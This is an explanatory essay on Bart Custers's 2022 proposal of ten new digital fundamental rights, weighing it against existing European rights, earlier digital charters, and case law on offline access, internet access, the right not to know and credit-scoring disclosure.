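# Bart Custers's Proposal for New Digital Fundamental Rights

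## Why Custers proposed new rights, and the case against adding them

Bart Custers is a professor of law and data science at Leiden University in the Netherlands, with a background in both law and applied physics. Until 2016 he headed a research department on crime and law enforcement at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. He has written mostly on profiling, privacy, discrimination and big data.

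In *New digital rights*, published in *Computer Law and Security Review*, Custers (2022) asked which rights citizens would get if someone drew up the list from scratch today. He proposed ten, including a right to be offline, a right not to know and a right to change your mind. An earlier version, "Nieuwe digitale (grond)rechten" ("New digital (fundamental) rights"), appeared in 2019 in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*. Custers (2021) also discussed several of these rights in his inaugural lecture at Leiden, *Het recht van de toekomst* ("The law of the future").

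A constitution or human rights treaty sets out fundamental rights, which ordinary laws must respect. People in the EU have fundamental rights under their national constitutions and two other documents. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a 1950 treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (EU Charter) became binding in 2009 and applies mainly to the EU's own institutions. The Charter protects privacy and personal data in separate articles, whereas the ECHR has only a right to respect for private and family life. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It gives people rights against whoever holds data about them, but it ranks below the Charter because it is ordinary legislation that the EU can amend.

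### The argument for a fresh list

Custers sorts the legal problems that new technology raises into three types. In the first, a technology interferes with a single existing right, as when risk profiling discriminates against a group. In the second, two rights or interests conflict. For example, a wiretap helps a criminal investigation but intrudes on the suspect's privacy, so a court has to weigh one against the other. Courts can do this because most rights in the ECHR are relative, meaning that a state may limit them for good reasons. A few, such as the ban on torture, are absolute and cannot be weighed against other interests. In the third type, no right exists yet. People who wanted old information about themselves removed from view had no such right until European law recognised a "right to be forgotten", and there is still no right to anonymity.

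Lawyers have plenty of case law and commentary on the first two types. Custers thinks the habits they learn there are one reason the third gets so little attention. Lawyers usually ask whether an existing rule covers a new thing, such as whether bitcoin is money or an email is a letter, and that question rarely leads them to a right that nobody has written down. In his lecture he used the Dutch constitution as an example. It protected the secrecy of letters, telephone and telegraph, so WhatsApp fell outside its literal text, though perhaps not outside its purpose. Parliament approved new wording at a first reading in 2017, but the second reading that a constitutional amendment requires had still not taken place when Custers spoke in May 2021.

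The amendment has since passed, as Wytze van der Woude, the Dutch interior ministry's director of constitutional affairs, reports in his preface to *De Grondwet en nieuwe technologie* ("The constitution and new technology"), a collection of essays by van Beers, Custers and colleagues (2024) that the ministry commissioned. He adds that the other recommendations for updating fundamental rights, from commissions of 2000 and 2010, led to no changes. This supports Custers's point that old catalogues of rights age badly. It also suggests that adding an entirely new right might take a long time, since it took more than ten years to bring email under the secrecy of letters.

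Custers begins his case for new rights with the age of the existing ones. He says the ECHR predates computers, databases and the internet, although some computers did exist by 1950. He grants that general wording has served the old rights well, since courts can apply a broad phrase to things its drafters never saw. But the values behind the wording may have changed. People now disclose far more about themselves than they used to, perhaps because they care less about privacy or because they are trading it for an online reputation. Custers calls the research inconclusive, because many people say they are concerned about their privacy but act as if they were not, a pattern known as the privacy paradox.

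His other example of shifting values is personalised pricing, where a seller uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. He reports that some food delivery platforms charge 50% more in wealthy neighbourhoods and that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is almost empty. Discrimination law developed around traits such as gender, ethnicity and religion, not postcode or battery level, and Custers asks whether those traits still match what people find unfair.

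I think the example is weaker than it looks.

For Uber, Custers cites a newspaper report. According to its headline, the company knows that customers with dying batteries are more likely to accept surge pricing, but that doesn't show that it charges them more. Even if the practice is common, the obvious fix is to add a ground to the existing ban on discrimination, which doesn't require a new right. (Custers's own essay in the Dutch collection deals with grounds of discrimination in the digital age.) Data protection is a better example for him, because a legislature did decide that the old right was no longer enough. Lawyers used to treat data protection as an aspect of privacy, until the EU Charter gave it its own article. Custers notes, however, that the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot regards it as an ordinary consumer right that should never have been made a fundamental one.

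People also cannot tell how far their rights protect them, because few of these questions have reached a court and technology tends to move on before the case law settles. Custers sees the sense in applying the old rights to find out where they fail, but he expects lawyers to meet each failure by stretching the old text a little further. That works for some time, but he writes that it eventually "may yield untenable distortions", with the rights drifting from their original goals and legal certainty suffering. He gives no example of a right that has already been distorted in this way. He instead proposes a thought experiment in which we set the existing rights aside and ask which additional ones the digital era needs. He concedes that the gaps "may not be that large".

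### Ten rights and their status

Custers attaches four disclaimers to the list. He wants to show why each right is worth discussing, but he does not advocate turning all of them into law, and he leaves it to further research whether any is desirable or workable. He offers no wording and does not decide whether a right belongs in a constitution or in ordinary legislation, because he thinks drafting questions would distract from first establishing what people need. He does not claim that the list is complete, since nobody has a systematic method for producing a complete one. Finally, he counts a right as new even if a few jurisdictions have already legislated it, or if it exists offline but has not yet been extended to the digital world.

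Custers numbers nine rights in his text. He covers a tenth, a right to digital education, in a few lines at the end of the passage on internet access, then lists it separately in the table at the end of the catalogue.

| Right | Status according to Custers |
|---|---|
| To be offline | Introduced in some countries |
| To internet access | Introduced in some countries |
| Not to know | Novel concept, only in literature |
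| To change your mind | Novel concept, only in literature |
| To start over with a clean digital slate | First, limited attempt in the GDPR's right to erasure |
| To expiry dates for data | Novel concept, only in literature |
| To know the value of your data | Novel concept, only in literature |
| To a clean digital environment | Extension of an existing non-digital right |
| To a safe digital environment | Extension of an existing non-digital right |
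| To digital education | Extension of an existing non-digital right |

The labels are rough. For example, "Only in literature" covers both the right not to know, which medical ethicists have written a great deal about, and the right to expiry dates, which Custers himself says the current literature does not discuss.

Custers thinks introducing the three extensions could be "relatively uncomplicated" because most jurisdictions would only have to rephrase the existing right or interpret it in a digital context. But he warned about interpreting old rights in a digital context a few pages earlier, and he concludes that slight changes to existing fundamental rights will not be enough for his suggestions. These passages are consistent only if the warning concerns rights with no offline predecessor. In that case, the argument for starting from scratch covers at most seven of the ten rights he proposes.

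### Earlier charters and the debate Custers did not find

Custers writes that each source he could identify deals with only one new right. He also sees no continuing debate, in most countries or at EU level, about whether the catalogues of fundamental rights are complete.

The first claim is wrong. In December 2016 a group of mainly German experts, with help from the Zeit foundation, launched a Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Despite its name, it is not an EU text; the group wanted it to complement the EU Charter. A revised draft followed at the end of April 2018, according to the German legal weekly Betriebs-Berater (2018). *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, a book chapter surveying such proposals, singles out the articles on automated decisions, which require transparent criteria and give everyone a right to independent human review. The drafters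 meant the rights to apply to internet platforms as well as states. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister and one of the first signatories, complained in *Kampf für digitale Grundrechte* (2016) ("Fight for digital fundamental rights") that neither the EU Charter nor the German constitution had concrete answers to digitisation.

Scholars had also been proposing new rights, several at a time. In the Dutch collection by van Beers and colleagues, Britta van Beers points to a 2017 article by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, which set off a debate about "neurorights" such as mental integrity, psychological continuity and cognitive liberty. She also cites Shoshana Zuboff, who argues for a "right to the future tense" and a "right to sanctuary" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The German charter and the neurorights article predate even the Dutch version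 of Custers's piece.

Custers could have defended a narrower claim more easily, because much of the content of these documents is old. Celeste, in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions*, writes of many internet bills of rights over the past few decades. One of the better known is the Charter of Human Rights and Principles for the Internet, which civil society groups and academics completed in 2011 and modeled on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its drafters identified only one new right, access to the internet. Custers also gives reasons for and objections to each of his proposals, while charters tend only to state their articles.

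Two more lists appeared in 2021, the year Custers finished the English article. In April the lawyer and novelist Ferdinand von Schirach published *Jeder Mensch* ("Everyone"), a booklet proposing new European rights. Verfassungsblog's *Not everyone* (2021) counted five. Bodnar (2022), in *What new rights do we need to better protect ourselves*, counted six by including a right to go to the European courts over systematic violations. Only two are plainly digital: a right to digital self-determination, with a ban on excessive profiling, and a right to transparent, verifiable and fair algorithms, with major decisions left to human beings. The others include rights to a healthy environment and to goods made without human rights abuses. More than 270,000 people supported the proposal, but the convention von Schirach wanted, to enlarge the EU Charter, never took place. In July the Spanish government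 presented a much broader Charter of Digital Rights, which includes a right to a digital identity, a right to public participation by digital means and a right for older people to access digital environments. Several of these rights need further legislation to supply the details.

Custers's second claim holds up better. He may be right about "most countries", although Germany and Spain clearly had a debate and the Netherlands had held one on and off since 2000. At EU level, he himself reports that the European Parliament had called for a right to disconnect from work, but the institutions mostly discussed existing rights. The European Commission's *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age* (2021), for example, reported on how the EU Charter applied. The Commission proposed the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles in January 2022, after Custers's article, and Agence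 Europe's *European Parliament, EU Council and European Commission approve joint Declaration* dates its approval to 15 December of that year. Eurasia Review's *European Commission Puts Forth EU's Values And Principles For The Digital Age* reported that the proposal would not provide any new rights, despite its title.

### Reading old rights anew

The reluctance to add new rights rests on the view that existing rights are adequate and the task is to apply them. In 2012 the UN Human Rights Council resolved that the rights people have offline must also be protected online. Cocito and De Hert (2023), in *The transformative nature of the EU Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles*, call the resulting approach "normative equivalency".

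Kettemann and Böck (2024) defend this position in *The Rights We Have Are Always On*, a study funded by the Austrian foreign ministry. They criticize such proposals in general rather than Custers's list. They write that calls for new human rights are "misguided" and liable to undermine commitments that states have already made. They ask whether it makes more sense to demand a right to "digital dignity" or to make digital platforms bring their terms of service into line with the rule of law. The second requires only applying existing rights horizontally, that is, against private companies as well as states. They admit that courts lag behind technology, but do not consider this a fundamental problem, and recommend capacity-building and awareness-raising.

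Custers could reply that this lag is his point, since people live with the uncertainty in the meantime. He could also point to the study's executive summary, where Kettemann and Böck call internet access, the second right on his list, a "fundamental right" that obliges states to keep the network available. If they mean that it already follows from freedom of expression, their position is consistent, but it depends heavily on how much can be derived from an existing right.

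The right to be forgotten, Custers's standard example of a right that did not exist, is good evidence for the case against adding new rights, because it came first from a court. In *Google Spain v. Costeja González* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine's list of results for a person's name could seriously affect the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU Charter, and that those rights had to be balanced against other users' interest in finding the information. The GDPR's article on erasure came afterwards. The court therefore closed a gap of the third type by interpreting existing rights, without anyone drafting a new fundamental right. However, one of the two rights it relied on, data protection, was itself a recent addition to the catalogue, which favours Custers.

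*How far can you go?* (Shany, 2025) examines the limits of dynamic interpretation, which means reading an old treaty or constitutional right to cover circumstances its drafters did not foresee. Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts this as normal for human rights treaties because their language is abstract. But he wants interpretations to remain somewhat tied to the words the states agreed on, what the drafters intended, and what the states that joined can legitimately expect. Freedom of expression online causes little difficulty, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, protects information shared through "any other media", which includes the internet.

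Privacy is a harder case because interpreters have already extended it to cover limits on police searches, protection of reputation, sexual and reproductive choice, measures against air pollution and forced evictions, and now data protection. Shany calls the result a "mega-human right". When one right has so many purposes, they give judges little guidance in interpreting it, and the people who have to respect it cannot easily tell what they must do. Shany thus supplies the example missing from Custers's warning about distortions, despite thinking that interpretation can otherwise achieve a fair amount, including for some aspects of internet access and of the right to be forgotten.

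Shany proposes five questions for deciding whether a digital right fits inside an old treaty:

- Did the drafters show any intention of making the provision future-proof?
- Does the new reading protect an existing need under new conditions, or a completely new need?
- Would it produce a mega-human right that is difficult to apply?
- Would it depart far from the purpose or core of the provision?
- Do the states that joined the treaty support the extension?

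The second question divides the proposed rights in nearly the same way as Custers's table. Safety and education are old needs, and applying existing rights to them online takes little interpretation. It is much harder to read into a 1950 treaty an interest in the value of one's data or in having them expire. On Shany's reasoning, then, interpretation of existing rights could cover the extensions, but most of the "novel concepts" would need a new text.

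It is less clear whether such a text could take the form of a treaty. States last concluded a major global human rights treaty in 2006, and Shany finds it paradoxical that governments and others grow more inclined to insist that a new treaty is unnecessary as one becomes less likely. Some of the confidence in existing rights may come from this political difficulty rather than from a finding that they suffice. Custers partly avoids the problem because he leaves open whether his rights should be fundamental at all, and digital rights have so far usually been set out in ordinary legislation such as the GDPR.

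Making any of the ten a human right would also mean answering the objection that too many rights weaken the rest. In 1984 the international lawyer Philip Alston proposed criteria for new human rights, which *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* summarises. A new right should add social value, not repeat an existing right, be capable of a high degree of international consensus, and be precise enough to yield identifiable rights and obligations. Custers's list does badly on these criteria, partly by design. His three extensions come close to repeating existing rights, and none of the ten is precise, since he declined to draft any of them. They are also far from international consensus, although the same chapter points out that a human right need not be universal. The ban on the death penalty, for example, is a human right in Europe but not in much of the world.

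Custers could answer that Alston's criteria are for finished proposals. He wants comparative research first, then a public and political debate about which rights people need, and only then a decision on wording and legal rank. This order is sensible for politics but has a drawback for testing ideas, because it is hard to see whether a proposed right repeats an existing one until somebody writes it down.

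Some scholars take positions in between. Van Beers would leave the dispute over new rights unresolved and add human dignity to the Dutch constitution, as a principle that judges and legislators could apply to any technology. Shany recommends soft law, meaning non-binding declarations and guidelines that may lead to a new treaty or change what states expect of an existing one. The EU's 2022 declaration is an example of soft law. In *Relying on digital principles to complement existing rights* (2025), Cocito and de Hert ask whether the EU should now go further and codify new digital rights. They find that codifying them would better fit the aims of those who have been pressing for such rights, including the European Parliament.

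## The rights to be offline, to be online, and to a clean and safe digital environment

### The right to be offline

Some employees already have a version of the right to be offline. Since 2017, the French *droit à la déconnexion*, or right to disconnect, has required companies with fifty or more employees to negotiate with their staff about when the employer may contact them. Custers writes that nobody may contact employees outside the agreed hours, but the law is weaker. If the talks fail, the employer draws up its own policy after consulting staff representatives. He also mentions Italy, which has a similar right in its labour law, and Germany, where the employment ministry banned managers from contacting staff after hours. The German ban was a workplace rule for the ministry's own staff, not a legal right.

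Custers asks whether people should be free to choose, in any part of life, whether to be online. People may find it exhausting to be online all the time and to have others expect it of them, and the effects Custers lists include insomnia, fatigue and trouble concentrating. He thinks the existing rights to privacy and data protection don't address this harm. Data protection covers only personal data, so it doesn't help someone who is exhausted but completely anonymous online. Someone who communicates through a confidential channel may also be exhausted, even though their privacy is intact.

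In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) make a parallel argument about AI at work. They point out that software for managing staff can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. They cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain and exhaustion. This association could arise because monitoring causes the strain or because stressful workplaces are quicker to adopt monitoring. They propose legislation on risk assessment and human review, together with collective bargaining, rather than a new fundamental right.

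Custers's proposed right to be offline would have to deal with both institutional pressure and compulsion. Banks in many countries expect customers to bank online and charge extra if they cannot or will not, and many tax authorities prefer online returns. Other people cannot stop gaming or checking social media, and some of them end up in "digital detox" camps. A right suits the institutional problem better, because a court can order a tax office to accept a paper form, while someone who compulsively checks their phone has nobody comparable to sue. Custers hopes the right would signal to social media companies that they should want healthy users rather than addicted ones, but if a platform's design is the problem, rules on design would address it more directly than a right that each user has to invoke. He also concedes that such rights may be hard to put into practice, since even the French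 right to disconnect met resistance from the country's work culture.

### The right to disconnect in the EU

The European Parliament called for an EU-wide right to disconnect in January 2021, according to Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), but there still isn't one. Custers dates the call to December 2020, when the responsible committee voted. Parliament wanted a directive covering all workers in the public and private sectors. Trade unions and employers first tried to reach their own agreement on telework and disconnection, but failed. The Commission then consulted them in two rounds, from April to June 2024 and from July to October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Telework and right to disconnect*.

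The question has since become part of a larger proposal, the Quality Jobs Act. The Commission named the right to disconnect in its first consultation on the Act, in December 2025. The right is not among the five priority areas in the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), published in July, although one of them covers health and safety, including psychosocial risks. The omission may not mean much, because, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the findings of the earlier consultation are to feed into the Act. However, the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes existing EU rules as already protecting working time and health, and existing protection is the usual reason for not adding a right.

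Williams Jimenez (2026) reports in *Parliament Has Spoken* that Parliament voted 413 to 210 in October 2026 for binding rules on psychosocial risks. In the report it adopted, Parliament also asked for measures to strengthen workers' right to switch off. Erne (2026) writes in *Burnout* that employers' federations wanted every reference to new EU legislation removed. The Commission had not published the Act by 1 December, when the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers and two other union federations rallied 800 workers outside its headquarters. So even the narrow, work-related version of Custers's right to be offline has no EU-wide legal basis yet, and the Act may or may not provide one.

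### Public services without the internet

Outside employment law, the debate has focused on pressure from institutions to use the internet. In 2024 the legal scholar Dariusz Kloza published "The right not to use the internet" in the same journal as Custers's article. A book of the same title, edited by Kloza, Kużelewska and colleagues (2025), starts from the observation that internet use has changed from an option into a de facto obligation for anyone who exercises rights or fulfils duties. This generalises Custers's tax-return example, with much less emphasis on exhaustion.

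The Belgian region of Wallonia passed a decree in 2021 requiring that people be able to complete every administrative procedure on paper, according to *Human Rights and Digital Choice* (Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk, 2025). In June 2023, about 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved adding Article 21A, on "digital integrity", to the cantonal constitution. The article includes a right to an offline life. Voters in the canton of Neuchâtel approved a similar article in November 2024. Kużelewska and colleagues take the Swiss amendments to mean that a canton can never put its services entirely online, but Geneva's article does not define an offline life, so the courts may have to decide how far the right extends.

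France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, was more cautious when it ruled in June 2022 on the interior ministry's decision to accept certain immigration applications only online. The court found no general right to a paper procedure, but it held that the administration must ensure "normal access" to public services. This means helping people who lack digital tools or skills, and offering another route to those who cannot use the online tool at all because of their circumstances and the way it works. The ministry had done neither, so the online-only requirement was illegal. The same reasoning would seem to apply if an office replaced its counter staff with an AI assistant that some applicants could not use.

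Kużelewska and colleagues cite the Dutch version of Custers's article among the first works on the subject, but they conclude that Europeans already have a right not to use the internet. They derive it from four sources:

- **Privacy.** The European Court of Human Rights reads "private life" in Article 8 of the ECHR broadly enough to include personal autonomy, so a decision to live offline could fall under it.
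- **Self-determination.** No article of the ECHR or the EU Charter names this right, but it underlies several of them and supports the same conclusion.
- **Freedom of expression.** The Court has recognised a right not to join an association. By analogy, there may be a right not to communicate through a particular channel.
- **Equality.** Older and disabled people are more likely to have trouble with online services, so a service that exists only online may discriminate against them indirectly.

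A court would then weigh the burden on the individual against the state's interest in efficiency and ask whether a paper option or personal assistance could have served the same purpose.

The equality argument is the strongest of the four, and the French ruling comes close to it. But that argument protects people who cannot use the internet, whereas Custers's right also covers people who could use it but would rather not. This second group would have to rely mainly on privacy, and Kużelewska and colleagues note that an interference must reach a minimum level of seriousness before Article 8 applies. In 1986 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court, found no right to refuse to buy a school uniform. Judges might well see filing a tax return online as a similar inconvenience. None of the Strasbourg cases in the article concerns a person who refused to go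 online. The leading one on autonomy, *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), was brought by a woman who wanted help to end her life, and she lost.

Banks, one of Custers's two main examples, are a further difficulty because the ECHR binds states, not private companies. Kuželewska and colleagues accept that governments may have to regulate to make banks, health services and utilities offer offline access without extra fees. Existing rights therefore do not settle the banking example without new legislation.

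They also argue that a separate right would not be universal, since only 39% of people in Africa use the internet. This is a weak objection to a European right, and they grant that Europe could conceivably introduce one. It also leaves out how much a person without a connection could lose when a service moves online.

They describe the current protection as "piecemeal and implicit". Wallonia's decree does more for people who simply prefer paper than any of the case law they cite, because it doesn't require those people to give a reason. That is a good argument for writing the offline option into law, but a weaker one for making it a fundamental right, since a regional decree was enough.

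### Internet access and digital education

Custers notes the objection to the right to disconnect that staying offline is a free choice only for people who could go online. He therefore also proposes a right to internet access. He argues that people without access can be excluded because some goods and services are available only online or cost much more offline. Applying for a job more or less requires a connection, as does filing taxes when the tax authority accepts only online returns. Faster networks may make things worse for people who cannot afford new equipment or learn to use it. People who fall behind may also be easier to manipulate because they have more trouble finding reliable information.

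Custers acknowledges that lack of internet access may not be a big issue in most developed countries. In the EU, 90% of households had internet access in 2019, up from 64% ten years earlier. But near-universal access can leave the remaining households worse off, because banks and government offices have less reason to keep branches open for them.

It is hard to say what the right to be online would entitle anyone to. In 2010, Finland made a 1 Mbit/s broadband connection a legal right. Custers adds that Finland raised this to 100 Mbit/s in 2015, but that figure was a government target for that year, not the legal minimum. A numerical guarantee is easy to enforce but goes out of date quickly, so it fits better in ordinary legislation than in a constitution. According to Custers, Greece and Spain instead gave their governments a duty of care to provide access.

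Custers's French example involves a different kind of right. Citing a report in the *Daily Mail*, he writes that the French Constitutional Council ruled in 2009 that internet access is a human right. In fact, the Council struck down part of a law against illegal downloading that would have allowed an authority to cut off a person's connection without a judge. It held that because the internet had become so important for expression and communication, such a penalty affected freedom of communication, a fundamental right guaranteed by the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The decision protects people who have a connection from losing it without a court's involvement, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a connection.

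The European Court of Human Rights has ruled similarly. It ruled against Turkey in 2012 for blocking Google sites wholesale, and in 2016 it upheld a prisoner's right to visit certain websites in a case against Estonia. The 2016 UN resolution that Custers cites also focuses on governments that deliberately disrupt access. Freedom of expression thus already provides much of the protection people need when a state takes access away. But Custers is mostly concerned with people who can't afford a connection or don't know how to use one. For them, a new right, or at least a funded public service, would add to what freedom of expression already provides.

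Custers thinks a right to digital education could reduce digital illiteracy. In 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe said that over 40% of Europeans lacked basic digital skills, and the EU aims to have all public services online by 2030.

However, education could undermine the right to be offline. Kużelewska and colleagues describe a policy of training people while keeping other channels open until no one is left behind. If the training succeeded, fewer people could say they were unable to use a website, and the equality argument for paper forms would be much weaker. Someone who had learned to use the tax portal but still disliked it would then need the right to choose that Custers proposes.

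### A clean digital environment

Custers borrows from environmental law for his eighth right. More than a hundred countries mention the environment in their constitutions, usually as a duty of the government, and in many of them legislation and court rulings have turned that duty into an individual right. Custers uses the security expert Bruce Schneier's comparison of data to pollution. People leave digital traces everywhere, often without meaning to. These traces can introduce noise and bias when someone combines them with other data and, like smog, make more relevant information harder to find.

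Custers suggests testing whether tools such as energy labels, emission quotas and emissions trading could work for data. Emissions trading would be hard to apply because data have no unit that corresponds to a fixed amount of harm. A regulator can count tonnes of carbon dioxide because each tonne does the same damage to the climate whichever factory releases it. But a gigabyte of holiday videos may harm nobody, while one wrong line in a credit file can stop someone from getting a mortgage.

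It is also unclear whom the pollution hurts. Noise in a profile may lead to a wrong decision about someone, but it may also protect a person who doesn't want a company to profile them accurately. Custers says that researchers should first find out whether and how much digital pollution harms people, and he leaves open whether protection should be a government duty or an individual right. With the harm unproven, his table seems too optimistic in treating the right to a clean digital environment as an extension of an existing right. The comparison with clean air is little more than a metaphor, because a right to clean air protects the body from known dangers.

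AI-generated text and images became common only after Custers wrote. In large quantities, they could make reliable material harder to find, which is the harm he calls smog, though they don't fit the other half of his description because they are not traces that people leave behind. A quota would still need a way to tell useful content from clutter, and a government that made that judgement would soon come into conflict with freedom of expression.

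Custers also suggests that a cleaner digital environment might reduce harm to the physical one, since blockchains can use a lot of electricity and batteries need lithium. But these harms are ordinary pollution and resource use, which existing environmental law can deal with without a digital right.

### A safe digital environment

Many countries have a duty of care for a safe society, and Custers asks whether it extends online. He thinks it clearly does in some cases, such as when one person threatens another over the internet, but finds it less clear for hate speech and misinformation. He notes that danger can come from careless users, badly designed systems or people with bad intentions. He accepts that no government can guarantee complete safety, but governments can set minimum standards, criminalise some conduct and make companies liable if they neglect security.

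The EU has since moved toward a safer digital environment through ordinary legislation. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Geneva went further by including a right to security in the digital space in Article 21A of its constitution, alongside the right to an offline life.

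Custers leaves open whether safety would be an individual right or only a duty of care that nobody can enforce, and how much a fundamental right would add to such laws depends on that choice. Under an unenforceable duty, a government could point to the legislation it has passed and say that it is doing its best. An individual right would let a victim of harm such as a preventable data breach argue in court that the state had failed to require adequate protection.

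The right to a clean and safe digital environment would be easiest to apply to insecure products, where it rarely conflicts with freedom of speech. It would be harder to apply to content. Custers observes elsewhere in the article that deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, can contribute to freedom of expression but can also spread false news. Courts would still have to balance safety against freedom of expression case by case.

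## The right not to know and the right to change your mind

A right not to know would let people refuse to be told what an organisation has predicted about them. A right to change your mind would help people whose feeds still reflect what they used to like. Both address profiling, the use of data to infer or predict a person's traits, behaviour or risks.

### Predictions people would rather not hear

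Custers illustrates the right not to know with life insurance. An applicant from a family with a hereditary disease often has to declare it, and may then pay a much higher premium or get no cover. Someone who doesn't know about the disease has nothing to declare, so learning about a risk can be expensive as well as upsetting. Custers adds that some people want to live without a "due date" but may come across their predicted life expectancy when they apply for a policy. The case for not knowing is strongest when no treatment or change of lifestyle would help.

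Insurers defend the duty to declare by arguing that people who know they are at high risk buy more cover, which raises premiums for everyone else. This argument doesn't apply to applicants who don't know their risk, because they have no advantage over the insurer. But their ignorance protects them only if the insurer doesn't know either. An insurer that can predict life expectancy from other data doesn't need to ask, and the applicant pays the higher premium without ever hearing the prediction. Limits on what insurers may ask or use would protect applicants better than a right not to know. The Dutch Medical Examinations Act, for example, restricts what life insurers may ask about genetic tests when the policy is below a certain amount.

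Custers also worries that predictions fulfil themselves. A voter who hears that they will probably choose a particular party may no longer choose freely. A couple can ignore general divorce statistics more easily than a personal forecast that their marriage will fail within five years. Custers thinks the couple may have a right to make their own mistakes and learn from them. He offers no evidence that people act on such forecasts, and some might set out to prove them wrong. A prediction can also fulfil itself without the person hearing it. A lender that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

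Custers's last example is software that predicts whether a five-year-old is straight or gay. He thinks making such a prediction at all may be undesirable, because children should find out for themselves who they are. This concern calls for a ban on the prediction, since a five-year-old can't invoke a right and much of the harm would come from parents or others who learned the result.

Custers says that big data makes many sensitive traits relatively easy to predict, and cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model could tell which was which from their Facebook likes 88% of the time. Judging a single man correctly is much harder. Health prediction has since become broader. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Artem Shmatko and colleagues trained an AI model on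 the medical histories of about 400,000 people in Britain and tested it on 1.9 million in Denmark. It estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Someone who takes a genetic test can decide beforehand whether to hear the result, but a model like this can use existing records to produce forecasts that nobody asked for.

### Autonomy and the hidden score

The usual objection to a right not to know is that keeping information from people is paternalistic and interferes with their autonomy. Custers replies that not knowing can also support autonomy, since it leaves people free to make mistakes and change their minds. He could have added that the right isn't paternalistic, because people would decide for themselves.

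John Harris and Kirsty Keywood made a harder version of the objection in a medical ethics paper, *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001). They argued that people need information to run their own lives, so autonomy cannot justify a right to ignorance that overrides competing claims. The objection is persuasive when the information affects a decision the person has to make, or when relatives could be at risk. It is much weaker for a divorce forecast that a couple never wanted.

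Custers distinguishes between not knowing that an organisation uses predictive analytics and not knowing what it has predicted. A right not to know about the use itself would conflict with the GDPR. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions, including profiling, without being asked, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data collected from the person, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere. Custers notes that people who would rather not know may come across this information in a privacy policy. He says Article 15 conflicts with such a right too, but that article gives people access to information only if they ask for it.

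A right not to hear the result fits the GDPR much better, because Articles 13 and 14 don't require the organisation to announce each prediction. But the GDPR has no express duty to withhold a prediction from someone who doesn't want to hear it. Such a duty would be awkward to apply, since an app that asks "Do you want to see your risk of dementia?" has already revealed that it has an estimate. People could avoid most of these questions by setting a general preference in advance, but they would first need to be told that profiling was taking place, and Custers sees that notice as an obstacle to the right.

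Custers admits that the right not to know becomes complicated when an organisation uses a prediction to decide on loans or mortgages. An applicant who is refused can roughly infer the score. If they still decline to see it, they can't find out whether it rests on someone else's debts or an old address, so they have little basis for a challenge. The right is most useful for predictions that nobody acts on, and a borrower would gain almost nothing from not seeing their credit score.

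### A right that already exists in medicine

A right not to know already exists in law for health information, although Custers writes that "nothing is codified in legislation" on such a right. Article 10(2) of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine, entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but requires others to respect their wish not to be informed. Article 10(3) allows restrictions in exceptional cases in the patient's interests.

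Custers's own country, the Netherlands, has signed the convention but not ratified it. Even so, Dutch law already included a right not to know before his proposal. Article 7:449 of the Dutch Civil Code requires care providers to withhold information from patients who don't want it, unless the resulting harm to the patient or others outweighs the patient's interest in not knowing.

Custers's claim is defensible if it covers only profiling outside medicine. The Dutch provision binds care providers, and it would be a stretch to apply the Oviedo Convention to a shop or a lender that infers an illness from someone's purchases. But then the right belongs with the extensions of existing rights in his table, not the novel concepts, and at most six of his ten rights have no offline predecessor. Custers (2019) had also treated the problem as one of existing law in his essay *Nepnieuws, filterbubbels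 en echokamers* ("Fake news, filter bubbles and echo chambers"), where he wrote that predicting sensitive traits can infringe people's privacy even when they don't know they have those traits.

### More disclosure since 2022

Since Custers wrote, European law has given people more ways to find out what an algorithm inferred about them. At the time, scholars disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and he did not propose one. The EU's Court of Justice has largely settled the question in two cases on credit scoring.

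In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court dealt with companies that calculate a score and leave the decision to another party, such as a bank. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A scoring company therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by arguing that the bank made the final decision.

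The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it need not disclose its algorithm (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*). If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

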